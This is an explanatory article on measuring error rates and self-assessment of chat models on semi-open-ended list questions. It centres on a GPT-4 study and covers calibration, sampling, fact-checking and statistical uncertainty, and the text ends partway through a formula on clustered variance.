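# How often chat models give wrong answers to open-ended questions, and how well they judge their own answers

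## What is being measured: questions with many answers, and a model's view of its own answers

A semi-open-ended question, such as "Tell me a list of land animals unique to Australia", has many correct answers, and anyone can check each answer against the objective conditions in the question. Researchers put such questions to chat models, the language models behind assistants like ChatGPT, because the obvious answers soon run out and the model keeps listing more. They want to know how many of the rarer answers are wrong and whether the model can identify the wrong ones.

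In their 2024 paper *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues put 953 questions of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-4. One asked for foods that are rich in vitamin A but low in fat. GPT-4 first listed carrots, spinach, sweet potato and kale. The researchers asked for more, and the list grew to 78 entries. Number 46, raspberries, was wrong. Yet when the researchers asked separately which vitamins raspberries are rich in, GPT-4 listed C, K, E and the B-complex, and added that the fruit has small amounts of vitamin A. Seven of the list's last 17 entries repeated earlier ones under slightly different names, including "Raspberry" at number 74.

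The same question also produced the opposite mistake. LLaMA-2-13B, a smaller model that the researchers used to find answers GPT-4 had left out, gave plantains as an answer. The fact-check accepted plantains, but GPT-4's reply to a direct question described their vitamin A as "not in very high amounts". Both cases depend on the word "rich", for which the question sets no threshold. Even a question with objective conditions can have borderline answers that are open to dispute.

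### Between closed and open questions

A closed question has a small, fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, true or false, or one option out of four. Some researchers also class short-answer questions as closed, as *Beyond MedQA* (2025) notes for medicine, where a grader can compare a drug dose with the reference figure. At the other end of the range, a request for an opinion, an explanation or an essay can have many quite different good replies, and no set of facts determines which replies are good.

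Semi-open-ended questions fall in between. Each food on the vitamin A list is right or wrong by itself, and a grader can usually check it against a nutrition table. But the grader can seldom list every right answer in advance, and so has no good way to score what the model leaves out. Wen and colleagues estimate that a question about Australia's native animals may have hundreds of right answers.

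*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) avoids that problem by using questions whose complete answer is a list of 3 to 10 items in a Wikipedia table, such as which American college teams went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. This makes it possible to count the items a model omits as well as those it invents. However, because each question has at most ten right answers, the paper doesn't test how models do as far down a list as number 46.

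For questions with several answers, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) grades a reply as correct if every item in it belongs to the correct set, even if the reply contains only one item. A model that answers "carrots" and stops therefore gets full marks. Wrong items such as "raspberries" appear only when the model is asked for more, so any error rate for lists depends on how long the researchers made the lists.

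### Partly answerable questions and the knowledge boundary

Researchers call the limit of what a model can reliably answer its knowledge boundary. The simplest way to draw this boundary is to separate questions the model can confidently answer from questions it cannot, as Wang and Lu (2026) do in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*.

GPT-4 can answer only part of the vitamin A question. It is right about carrots and kale but wrong about raspberries. Wen and colleagues call such questions partially answerable. Because the same list can contain both right and wrong answers, researchers need to test each answer separately. A single verdict on the whole question would hide which answers the model got right.

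A further difficulty is that GPT-4 got the vitamin content of raspberries right under one wording and wrong under another. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) offers definitions that cover such cases. A fact lies inside a model's outward boundary if, for every wording that researchers have tried, the model assigns the right answer a probability above a chosen threshold. It lies inside the parametric boundary if at least one possible wording meets that threshold. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) A universal boundary encloses everything humans know and can express as question and answer. On these definitions, the vitamin content of raspberries falls inside GPT-4's parametric boundary but outside its outward one. The survey also discusses mixed lists of right and wrong answers under knowledge that humans lack too, which fits poorly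 here because humans know what raspberries contain.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested whether models fail because they don't know the facts or because they put lists together badly. They gave nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Their main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of right items that the model listed, so it is not an error rate. Without the page, and without extended reasoning before the answer, the best of their models (GPT-5.4) scored 36.5. With the page, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7, and every model they tried gained at least 34 points. At least for questions like theirs, models fail mostly because they don't recall the facts, though small models also had trouble extracting the answer from the page.

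### Where an answer's probability comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication, as Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, set out:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

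Suppose a model has a 0.02 probability of starting a new entry with "rasp" and a 0.95 probability of then continuing with "berries". The probability of the answer "raspberries" is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not give Wen and colleagues access to GPT-4's real probabilities.

The probabilities also depend on the model's stage of training. Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which may well respond to a question by writing more questions. Further training, on example conversations and ratings of replies, turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. This training also changes the probabilities, so a finding about a base model needs retesting on the chat model built from it. The version of GPT-4 that Wen and colleagues used is a chat model.

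When a question has many correct answers, they have to share the probability, so a low probability for one answer need not mean the model is unsure. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* with two questions about headache pills. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 tries, and a method that estimates confidence from the agreement between tries gives 0.9. Asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, the model again answers correctly 18 times, but its answers are split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the method gives 0.3.

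They found the same pattern in real data. As the number of correct answers per question went from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its confidence as measured by this method fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

### Why late answers are shakier

Wen and colleagues work from the assumption that models, like people, begin with the answers they are surest of. In their example, a list of animals unique to Australia opens with the red kangaroo and later includes the echidna, which also lives in New Guinea. They treat the last quarter of each list as the tail, where wrong answers are likely.

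The best support for the assumption comes from a study of prose. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths and checked every factual statement. Wikipedia or a web search supported about 94.5% of the statements at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. They then tested three explanations for the drop.

The explanation that held up for the lower accuracy of longer texts was that the model runs out of reliable facts. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on one topic, such as early life, it was less accurate than when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics (86.0% against 88.3% for early life and career). Early errors did not appear to cause later ones. When the researchers planted a false first sentence, such as a wrong birth date, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).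 Nor did a longer text seem harder to continue, since a 200-word section on a person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it. The gap between one topic and two is small, and the tests covered one model writing biographies rather than lists. Still, a list of 78 foods is a very clear case of a task where a model could run out of correct answers.

An answer's position in a list is only a rough guide to how sure the model is of it. Some sets have a customary order, and models tend to follow it. Schrader and colleagues found that Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, most often lists the sixteen German states alphabetically. Thuringia comes last because of its initial, and the model may be just as sure of it as of the others. Foods rich in vitamin A have no customary order, so position should be a better guide for them. An answer's absence is also weak evidence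 of how sure the model is of it. When the same model listed Formula 1 world champions, it left out some drivers who ranked high among its candidates for much of the list, because they never ranked first at any step.

Errors can also come early in a list. When asked for world capitals with more than two official languages, GPT-4 listed Montreal second, though Montreal is not a national capital. The raspberries are number 46 of 78, before the last quarter of the printed list, and only the duplicate at number 74 is in that quarter.

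### What counts as a wrong answer

Fact-checking means judging an answer against outside sources. Wen and colleagues call an answer correct if reliable sources support it, incorrect if they contradict it, and unverifiable if the available information is not enough to decide. They call an answer unqualified if it is incorrect or unverifiable.

"Unqualified" has nothing to do with tone here, although in ordinary English an unqualified statement is one made without a "perhaps". "Possibly raspberries" would still be an unqualified answer to the vitamin A question, whereas a flat "carrots" would not. Their name for tail answers, "ambiguous answers", is also awkward, since the answers need not have two meanings.

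The rate of unqualified answers includes unverifiable answers as well as incorrect ones, so it is an upper bound on the rate of false answers. Some unverifiable answers are presumably true but not documented where the checker looked.

### Judging one's own answers, with a weather forecaster

A self-assessment is a model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct. It can be a yes or no, or a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Weather forecasts illustrate the difference between the two properties that make such numbers useful.

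Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the predicted event happens. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated over the year. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella, because they never change.

Her colleague forecasts a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. His forecasts average 69% in a town where it rains on 30% of days, so he is overconfident. But anyone who notices the pattern can always tell from his forecast whether it will rain. He has discrimination, the ability to distinguish cases that come true from those that do not.

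A chat model can be well calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 60% of the foods it lists are right. If it gives every food a confidence of 60%, its calibration is perfect, but a reader can't use the scores to find the wrong foods. If it gives the right foods 99% and the wrong ones 95%, its calibration is poor, but a reader who knows to set a cutoff between those two scores can remove every error.

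### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The error rate is the share of answers in the model's list that are wrong, whether or not the model thinks they are right. Wen and colleagues found that about 40% of GPT-4's tail answers were unqualified.

To measure how well the model identifies its wrong answers when asked, the researchers present each answer to it again in a separate round of questions and compare its judgment with the fact-check. GPT-4's judgment did not match the fact-check for nearly three in ten tail answers.

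Only the original reply shows whether the model says so without being asked. AI researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or stops a list because it does not know. On vague questions, *AbstentionBench* (2025) gives credit for asking what the user means, and none for a single answer without any disclaimer. A list allows responses between these two, since a model can hedge one entry or stop early. GPT-4 declined to add more in about 7% of the questions. In the wording that Wen and colleagues quote, it apologises and says its list already includes all the correct answers, which ends the list but also vouches for every entry on it. The 7% is a share of questions, whereas the other two figures are shares of tail answers, so it cannot be compared directly with them.

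The raspberry example shows how much the three quantities can differ. The list was wrong, but GPT-4 had the fact roughly right when asked, and someone who read only the list could not have found that out. A change in the model can also affect one quantity without affecting the others. For example, a model that stops after ten foods will make fewer mistakes than one that lists 78, even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

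### The steps of a measurement

The order below follows Wen and colleagues, with their choices as the example.

1. Write questions that have many answers, objective conditions and facts that stay put from year to year. They had 953, across 32 subject areas.
2. Ask the model, then ask again for more, showing it what it has already listed. Three rounds gave an average of 52 answers per question.
3. Pick out the tail, on average 13 answers per question.
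4. Fact-check each tail answer against outside sources, by hand or with an automatic judge, which is a language model that does the checking in place of a person.
5. Ask the model about each of these answers without giving it the sources. Wen and colleagues used the same question for this as for the fact-check ("Does this answer belong to …?"), with web search switched on only for the fact-check.
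6. Compare the two sets of verdicts. If the model gave confidences, score their calibration and discrimination separately.
7. Go back to the original replies and look for any sign of doubt that the model gave without a prompt. Wen and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm afraid".

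## Writing the questions and collecting the rare answers

Wen and colleagues had a language model write their questions. They first asked it which subject areas a teacher could use to test students, and it suggested areas such as biology, geology and music. For each area they then told it to write as a professor who needs challenging questions, and promised a $100 tip for a perfect set. They also gave it two biology questions to imitate, one about land animals unique to Australia and one about fruits that grow on trees in tropical regions. The instructions set five rules:

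- Every question opens with "Tell me a list of", so that differences in phrasing don't affect the results.
- Every question has several limiting conditions, which make it harder.
- No question contains specific numbers, or vague descriptions such as "popular" or "long lifespan".
- The boundaries are clear enough for a checker to decide whether an answer belongs.
- The correct answers stay the same for a long time and don't change every year.

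One of the 953 resulting questions asks for deserts that an ancient sea once covered, and another asks for female Victorian writers whose work focuses on social reform.

Some of the questions that Wen and colleagues print break the paper's own rules. One asks for "famous" lighthouses on Atlantic islands, which is as vague as "popular". Another asks for fruits that are sources of "healthy fats". The rules also ban numbers, on the grounds that they make questions too hard to answer, and this makes the vagueness worse. A checker could settle whether raspberries are "rich" in vitamin A if the question set a threshold, such as 20% of the recommended daily amount per serving. The question about world capitals with more than two official languages does contain a number, which makes it easier to check. Anyone who repeats the study would probably do better to allow thresholds and accept harder questions.

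Whether a question's conditions are clear is separate from how many correct answers it has. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts questions by both properties. "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" has clear conditions and a finite set of answers. "Which continent is the most diverse?" also has a finite set, but the correct answer depends on what "diverse" means. "Write a poem about AI" is clear but has endless good answers. The capitals question is like the one about Nobel winners, and the vitamin A question is like the one about continents.

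### Three rounds and a cut at 75%

Wen and colleagues questioned GPT-4 Turbo. After the first round, they asked for more answers with prompts such as "Tell me more animals unique to Australia", then merged the three replies into one list. They labelled the first 75% of each list common-sense answers and the last 25% ambiguous answers. This gave them roughly 12,400 ambiguous answers to check, about 13 per question.

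Cutting the list by position takes little work and doesn't require the model's probabilities. But the three full lists in the paper show that it separates safe answers from doubtful ones poorly.

The list of capitals has 67 entries, and at least four of the first eight are wrong. London (number 1) has English as its only official language in practice, and Montreal (number 2), Johannesburg (number 6) and Biel/Bienne (number 8) aren't national capitals. Port Vila is in the tail, at number 59, but is correct, since Vanuatu's official languages are Bislama, English and French.

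The list of lighthouses has 97 entries, and the first two are also mistakes, because Pemaquid Point Light and Portland Head Light both stand on the mainland of Maine. Entry 6 is off the coast of California, entry 7 is on Lake Constance and entry 18 is in Australia. Wen and colleagues give Sand Island Light, in Alabama, as an example of a wrong ambiguous answer, but it is entry 46, well outside the last quarter.

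The cut works badly partly because questions differ in how many correct answers they have. Only a minority of countries have more than two official languages, so a list of 67 capitals of such countries must include wrong answers long before its last quarter. A question about Australia's native animals may have so many correct answers that a model could list 52, the average in this study, without running out of them.

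The cut also mixes two possible causes of error. If the three replies are about equally long, the last quarter of the merged list lies entirely within the third reply. Those answers come late in the list and also follow two requests for "more", which imply that more correct answers exist. The requests may lead a model to add entries that it would have left out of a single long reply.

### Removing repeats and checking the head

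GPT-4 repeated some foods near the end of its vitamin A list, including papayas, guavas and cantaloupes, which it had already listed in the first 30 entries. These repeats distort the tail, because counting them as rare answers tests easy knowledge but labels it as hard.

Removing the seven repeats leaves 71 foods, and the last quarter then begins at zucchini, number 54 on the original list. Strawberries, clementines, lima beans and cucumbers also move into the last quarter. "Raspberry" is removed as a repeat, so the last quarter no longer contains that error. Removing repeats can therefore raise or lower the measured error rate, depending on whether the repeated answers were right.

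Wen and colleagues converted words to lower case and to the singular before computing some of their scores. This matches "Raspberry" with "Raspberries", but it would not match "Cape Hatteras Lighthouse" (number 3) with "Hatteras Island Lighthouse" (number 85), two names for the same building. A more reliable method is to look up each answer in a database and merge answers that share an entry. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* for diseases, using the identifiers in a medical database, and for theorems, using the web page that confirmed each one.

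Researchers would also need to check some answers from the head of each list (the first 75%) to tell how much of the tail's 40% rate of unqualified answers is due to their position late in the list. Checking three random answers from each head would add about 2,900 checks to the 12,400, an increase of less than a quarter. With enough answers at each position, researchers could also place the cut where errors start to rise, instead of fixing it at 75% for every question.

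### Reaching answers the model did not list

GPT-4's lists were missing rarer answers. To find them, Wen and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the existing answers as examples and asked for others, but it mostly repeated itself.

They also raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model more likely to pick any unlikely token, including those that make no sense. After a few words, GPT-4 began to write scrambled text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to a language model, passed 1,000, compared with about 10 for GPT-4's normal output.

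They therefore used LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta whose internal numbers anyone can read and change. They asked it the same questions while lowering the scores of the answers GPT-4 had given.

At each step, LLaMA-2-13B represents the text so far as a column of 5,120 numbers, called *x*. Its final layer is a table, *E*, with a row of 5,120 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score:

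y₁ = Ex

Wen and colleagues call y₁ a set of probabilities, but *Ex* gives raw scores, which the model still has to convert into positive numbers that add up to 1. Their method changes the scores in three steps.

1. **Mark the existing answers.** They take the first token of each answer on GPT-4's list and call it an anchor token. They then build a column, Δy, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If there are *n* different anchor tokens, each gets the value 1/n, and every other token gets 0. The weights are equal because GPT-4's real probabilities are unknown.
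2. **Estimate what the anchor tokens have in common.** They look for a column δx that would produce Δy when multiplied by *E*. This means solving 32,000 equations with only 5,120 unknowns, which usually has no exact solution. The pseudo-inverse of *E*, written E⁺ and equal to (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ, gives the closest one: δx = E⁺Δy makes the sum of the squared differences between Eδx and Δy as small as possible.
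3. **Subtract the result.** Multiplying δx by *E* turns it back into a score for each token. They multiply these scores by λ, a number that sets the strength of the effect, and subtract them from the original scores:

y₂ = y₁ − λEE⁺Δy

LLaMA-2-13B then picks its next token using y₂ instead of y₁. Since y₁ = *Ex*, the formula is equivalent to y₂ = E(x − λδx). The method thus moves the model's representation of the text away from the answers already listed, by the same amount at every step.

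### Why near-duplicates lose score too

EE⁺ changes Δy because 5,120 numbers can't reproduce an arbitrary pattern across 32,000 tokens. Part of each anchor token's weight spreads to tokens with similar rows in *E*, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. If EE⁺ left Δy unchanged, the method would lower only the anchor tokens' scores.

Suppose, for example, that a vocabulary has only three tokens. "pea" and "peas" both have the row (1, 0), and "okra" has the row (0, 1). If *x* is (3, 2), the scores are 3 for "pea", 3 for "peas" and 2 for "okra". GPT-4 has already listed "pea", so Δy is (1, 0, 0).

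With λ = 4, subtracting λΔy directly gives scores of −1 for "pea", 3 for "peas" and 2 for "okra". "Peas" has the highest score, so the model is likely to repeat the same food in the plural. The pseudo-inverse instead changes Δy to (½, ½, 0), because nothing in the table distinguishes "pea" from "peas". Subtracting four times this gives scores of 1, 1 and 2, so "okra" has the highest score.

Using first tokens causes some problems. GPT-4's food list contains red bell peppers, red cabbage, red leaf lettuce and red grapes. If "red" is one token, all four share one anchor, which lowers the score of any new food that starts with "red" but does little to stop "bell peppers". LLaMA-2-13B's list opens with bell peppers. It also contains carrots and spinach, the first two foods GPT-4 gave, so the method reduces repetition but doesn't prevent it.

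For a given λ, the effect is also stronger when GPT-4's list is shorter. At λ = 80, the setting Wen and colleagues chose, each anchor token gets a weight of 4 before the spreading step if the list has 20 tokens, and a weight of 1 if it has 80.

### How much the method adds

Wen and colleagues measured overlap as the share of words in the new answers that also appear in GPT-4's response. Lower overlap is better if the aim is to find new answers. They compared ways to use LLaMA-2 on 200 questions drawn from their set.

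| Method | Overlap with GPT-4's list |
|---|---|
| Ask GPT-4 again, with its answers as examples | 0.535 |
| Ask LLaMA-2-13B, scores unchanged | 0.490 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, lower the anchor tokens only | 0.344 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, full method, λ = 60 | 0.419 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, full method, λ = 70 | 0.352 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, full method, λ = 80 | 0.326 |

Most of the improvement comes from lowering the anchor tokens, which reduces the overlap from 0.490 to 0.344. Adding the pseudo-inverse reduces it by only another 0.018. Changing λ from 70 to 80 has a larger effect, and at λ = 70 the full method does slightly worse than lowering the anchor tokens alone. The paper reports no error bars, so the gain from the pseudo-inverse could be chance. A researcher who wants new answers from an open model could start without the pseudo-inverse.

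Low overlap also doesn't mean the answers are good, since random words would overlap even less. For example, the last item on LLaMA-2-13B's list of low-fat foods is vegetable oil, which is almost pure fat. The answers come from LLaMA-2-13B, so their error rate describes that model. Researchers can use them to see what GPT-4 left out, and can ask GPT-4 to judge them, but can't use them to find out which answers GPT-4 would give with low probability.

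### Asking the same question thousands of times

Repeated sampling, which Wen and colleagues rejected as too expensive, collects rare answers from the model under study. Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They removed invalid answers using outside databases, merged duplicates and counted how often each remaining item appeared.

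From these counts they estimated how many items the model could still produce. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. If n₁ items have appeared once, n₂ twice and so on, the basic estimate of the new items in a second, equally large set of queries is:

new items ≈ n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

Suppose 40 theorems have appeared once, 15 twice, 6 three times and 2 four times. If we ignore higher counts, doubling the number of queries should produce about 40 − 15 + 6 − 2 = 29 new theorems.

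If the number of further queries is *t* times the original number, the terms become t·n₁, t²·n₂, t³·n₃ and so on. Li and colleagues set *t* to 100, which multiplies n₂ by 10,000, so a small error in the counts would cause a very large error in the result. They therefore used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms and drops those beyond a chosen point.

The estimates can change which model appears to know more. GPT-4o produced fewer distinct theorems than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (702 compared with 868), but its estimated total was higher (1,189 compared with 1,064). When the researchers hid part of their data and predicted what it contained, the predictions were close. But those tests went only as far as *t* = 3, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of estimates at *t* = 100.

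To measure errors, researchers would need to keep the invalid answers that Li and colleagues discarded. The method also requires many queries. Li and colleagues sent each model 30,000 queries requesting 600,000 entries in total, and GPT-4o's replies contained only 702 different theorems. Models often repeated famous ones such as the Pythagorean theorem. Li and colleagues got more variety by requesting 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, and by using a temperature of 1 instead of 0.7.

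Even a very large sample can miss something the model has learned. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. Each question had one correct answer, such as the author of a book. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

The researchers then added the correct answer by hand and scored all the candidates with a classifier, a small program they had trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The results may differ for questions that ask for a list, because a list gives a model more chances to mention an item.

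### Open sets and closed reference lists

All these methods leave the set of correct answers open, so someone has to check each new answer. A closed reference list makes checking much easier and lets researchers count omissions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran keep their lists valid by writing dates into the questions, as in "opened from 2000 to 2024".

A fixed list of correct answers works only if it is complete. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe". A reference answer of three cities would wrongly fail a reply that names three other European cities. For questions about Atlantic lighthouses or foods rich in vitamin A, a fixed list would probably penalise the rare correct answers that the study is trying to find.

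### List length and web search

Wen and colleagues let GPT-4 decide how many answers to give in each round, whereas Li and colleagues asked for a fixed number. A fixed number makes models easier to compare, but it can force mistakes. If a question has only 20 correct answers, a list of 50 must contain at least 30 wrong or repeated entries. Without a fixed number, a model can stop when it runs out of answers, but the comparison then favours models that stop early. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing error rates over the same positions, such as the first 10 answers and the next 10.

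Whether to allow web search depends on what the researchers want to measure. With search off, as in Wen and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, the list reflects what the model learned in training. With search on, it reflects the model and the search engine together, which is closer to what people get from an assistant that searches. But errors are harder to explain with search on, because they may come from a bad web page or from a misreading of a good one. The model may also find the same wrong page that the checker later relies on, in which case the check will pass the error.

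### Searching for hard questions automatically

Wen and colleagues wrote their questions before they knew which ones GPT-4 would find difficult. Wang and Lu built a system, Knowledge Boundary Discovery, that chooses each question in light of the answers so far. One model, GLM-4-9B, writes questions for a smaller model such as ChatGLM3-6B or LLaMA 7B-Chat. The system measures the entropy of each reply, which is high when the smaller model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

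E = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of token *w*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The system receives a reward equal to the absolute change in entropy from one reply to the next. It uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to learn which questions bring higher rewards. It usually picks the question with the highest expected reward, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

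Wang and Lu place a question inside the model's knowledge boundary if the entropy of the reply is 40 or less, and outside it if the entropy is 170 or more. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 replies fell in between. For example, the reply to "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" had an entropy of 26.63, and the reply to "Are there limits to human creativity?" had an entropy of 211.29.

These examples suggest that the system separates kinds of question more than known facts from unknown ones. The creativity question has no agreed answer, so a high score doesn't show that the model lacks a fact. Length probably affects the score too. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token can't exceed 16 bits, so scores near 200 must be totals over a whole reply. A long discussion will tend to score higher than the name of a treaty, even if the model is equally sure of both.

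Lists have the same problem as the headache drugs. A model that knows a hundred Australian animals could get a high entropy score because it has so many good options. A low score doesn't prove the model knows the answer either, since a model can be confidently wrong.

The system could still help if researchers restricted it to questions that meet Wen and colleagues' rules and replaced the entropy reward with one based on fact-checked errors. It would then search for questions on which models make many mistakes. Because the error rate would be higher on those questions than on ordinary ones, researchers would need a separate set of questions, chosen without regard to the model's answers, to estimate how often the model is wrong.

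## Checking the answers: human fact-checkers and automatic judges

Someone then has to decide which tail answers in these lists are right. Portsmouth Harbor Light, number 47 on GPT-4's list of famous lighthouses on Atlantic islands, shows how a careful checker would do this and where it gets difficult.

1. Write the answer as a claim that is either true or false: "Portsmouth Harbor Light stands on an island in the Atlantic Ocean." The claim should contain every condition that a source could settle, which here leaves out "famous".
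2. Search for sources that are likely to be reliable, such as a coastguard's register of lights or a nautical chart.
3. Weigh the sources. Two web pages with the same sentence probably have a common origin and count as one.
4. Label the claim correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and write down the reason.
5. Have a second person repeat the search without seeing the first label.
6. Compare the labels. If they differ, the two checkers show each other their sources, and a third person decides if they still disagree.

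The lighthouse stands in New Castle, New Hampshire, a town on islands at the mouth of the Piscataqua River. Checkers will easily agree on that, but they may disagree about whether an island in a river mouth is "in the Atlantic Ocean". Wen and colleagues use this lighthouse as an example of an answer that GPT-4 wrongly accepted, so their fact-check presumably rejected it. A checker with a looser reading would have accepted it. More searching won't settle this, so the checkers need a written rule that they apply to every lighthouse on the list.

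How often two checkers agree before they discuss their labels is a rough measure of how reliable the labels are. It looks too good when most answers are right. Suppose two checkers each pass 90% of answers at random. Both will pass the same answer 81% of the time and both will reject it 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of answers without reading any of them. A measure called Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

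κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two checkers actually agree on 91% of answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) had two people label each item in *LFQA-E*, a test of automatic judges on long answers, and got a kappa of about 0.65. Annotators had to reach 90% consistency on 35 practice items before they could begin.

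### Copilot first, people second

Wen and colleagues first gave each answer to Microsoft Copilot, a chat assistant that can search the web, with instructions to look for "highly credible information" and decide whether the answer belonged in the category. Eleven annotators with master's degrees then reviewed Copilot's replies, checked that its references were credible and decided whether each answer was true.

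It is unclear how many answers those annotators saw. Wen and colleagues describe the human review as part of their comparison of methods for finding new answers, which used 200 sampled questions. They don't plainly say that people also reviewed GPT-4's tail answers to all 953 questions. But they say they tested only one model because human annotation is expensive, which suggests that people checked many answers. At five minutes per answer, 12,400 answers would take over 1,000 hours, or about 94 hours for each annotator. That is possible, but some or most of the labels behind the 40% figure may have come from Copilot alone.

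The paper also doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other or how often they overruled Copilot. Either number would help readers judge the labels, especially since Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models at the time. If GPT-4 had learned a false fact in training, Copilot had probably learned it too, and only the web search could have kept that mistake out of the final label.

At least one printed example looks like an error in the fact-check. LLaMA-2-13B listed Rome as a capital with more than two official languages, and GPT-4 rejected it. Wen and colleagues count this rejection as a mistake by GPT-4. They also count as misinformation its statement that Rome's official language is Italian and not Latin. But Italy has one official language, Italian, so GPT-4 seems to have been right both times. (Latin is used officially by the Holy See, whose territory lies inside Rome, which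 may explain the confusion.)

Other evidence also suggests that the check was lenient. It accepted about three quarters of the new answers from LLaMA-2-13B, yet most of the 20 "capitals" on that model's printed list are wrong. Toronto, Hong Kong and São Paulo aren't national capitals, and France, Greece and Indonesia each have a single official language. However, this is only one list out of 200, so it may not be typical.

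### What happens when the checker sees the machine's verdict

Reviewing an existing verdict is faster than checking an answer from scratch, but a checker who reads "correct" above three links will probably open the links to see if they support the verdict. They are less likely to search for a source that contradicts it.

As an invented example, suppose Copilot mislabels 100 of 1,000 answers. A person working alone might catch 80 of these errors, while a person who starts from Copilot's verdict might catch only 40. The problem is hard to notice because the second person agrees with Copilot on 96% of answers and the first on only 92%, which makes the worse procedure look better validated. Two reviewers who have both read the same verdict will also tend to agree with each other, which raises their kappa without making the labels more accurate.

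A study can measure this effect by hiding the machine's verdict from the reviewers for a random half of the answers. If reviewers disagree with the machine much more often when they can't see its verdict, the other half needs checking again. Showing reviewers the links without the verdict is a compromise that takes less work, but they would still see only the pages that the machine retrieved.

### Answers that nobody can verify

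The fact-check found 31.60% of GPT-4's tail answers incorrect and 8.55% unverifiable. Wen and colleagues add the two together, but there are other defensible choices:

| Treatment of unverifiable answers | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 40.2% |
| Leave them out | 34.6% |
| Count them as right | 31.6% |

The number of unverifiable answers depends partly on how hard the checker looks. A checker who stops after one search will find more answers unverifiable than one who visits a library. The language of the sources also matters, since a Vietnamese fruit may be well documented in Vietnamese but hardly at all in English. Both problems are worse for rare answers, so a model that lists obscure but correct items can end up with a higher error rate than one that sticks to famous ones. Reporting the three labels separately lets readers see how much of the difference between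 two models comes from unverifiable answers.

Checkers also need to know when to use the label. In the prompt they print, Wen and colleagues ask only whether the answer belongs in the category and don't mention a third option, although their worked examples may have shown one.

### Why 12,400 answers count for far fewer

The 40% figure is less precise than the sample of 12,400 tail answers makes it look, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. A question with few correct answers, like the one about capitals, will have many errors in its tail, and a single decision about what "rich" means can change the labels of a dozen foods.

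The published results show that this tendency is strong. If every tail answer had a 40.15% chance of being unqualified, regardless of the question, a question with 13 tail answers would have a 0.5985¹³, or about 0.1%, chance of having no unqualified ones. That would be about one of the 953 questions. Wen and colleagues found no unqualified answers for 17.1% of the questions, or about 163. Some tails were shorter than 13, but this can't explain the whole gap, because even a tail of five answers would have no unqualified ones only 8% of the time.

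A small example shows what this does to the uncertainty. A researcher checks ten answers to each of four questions and finds 9, 8, 1 and 0 errors, an error rate of 45%. If she treats the 40 answers as independent, the standard error (the typical distance between her result and the rate she would find with unlimited data) is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points

But she has sampled only four questions, with error rates of 90%, 80%, 10% and 0%. The standard deviation of these four rates is 47 points. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 23 points, almost three times as large. With another four questions, she could easily have found an average error rate of 25% or 65%.

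When each question has the same number of answers, *m*, clustering multiplies the variance of the error rate by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

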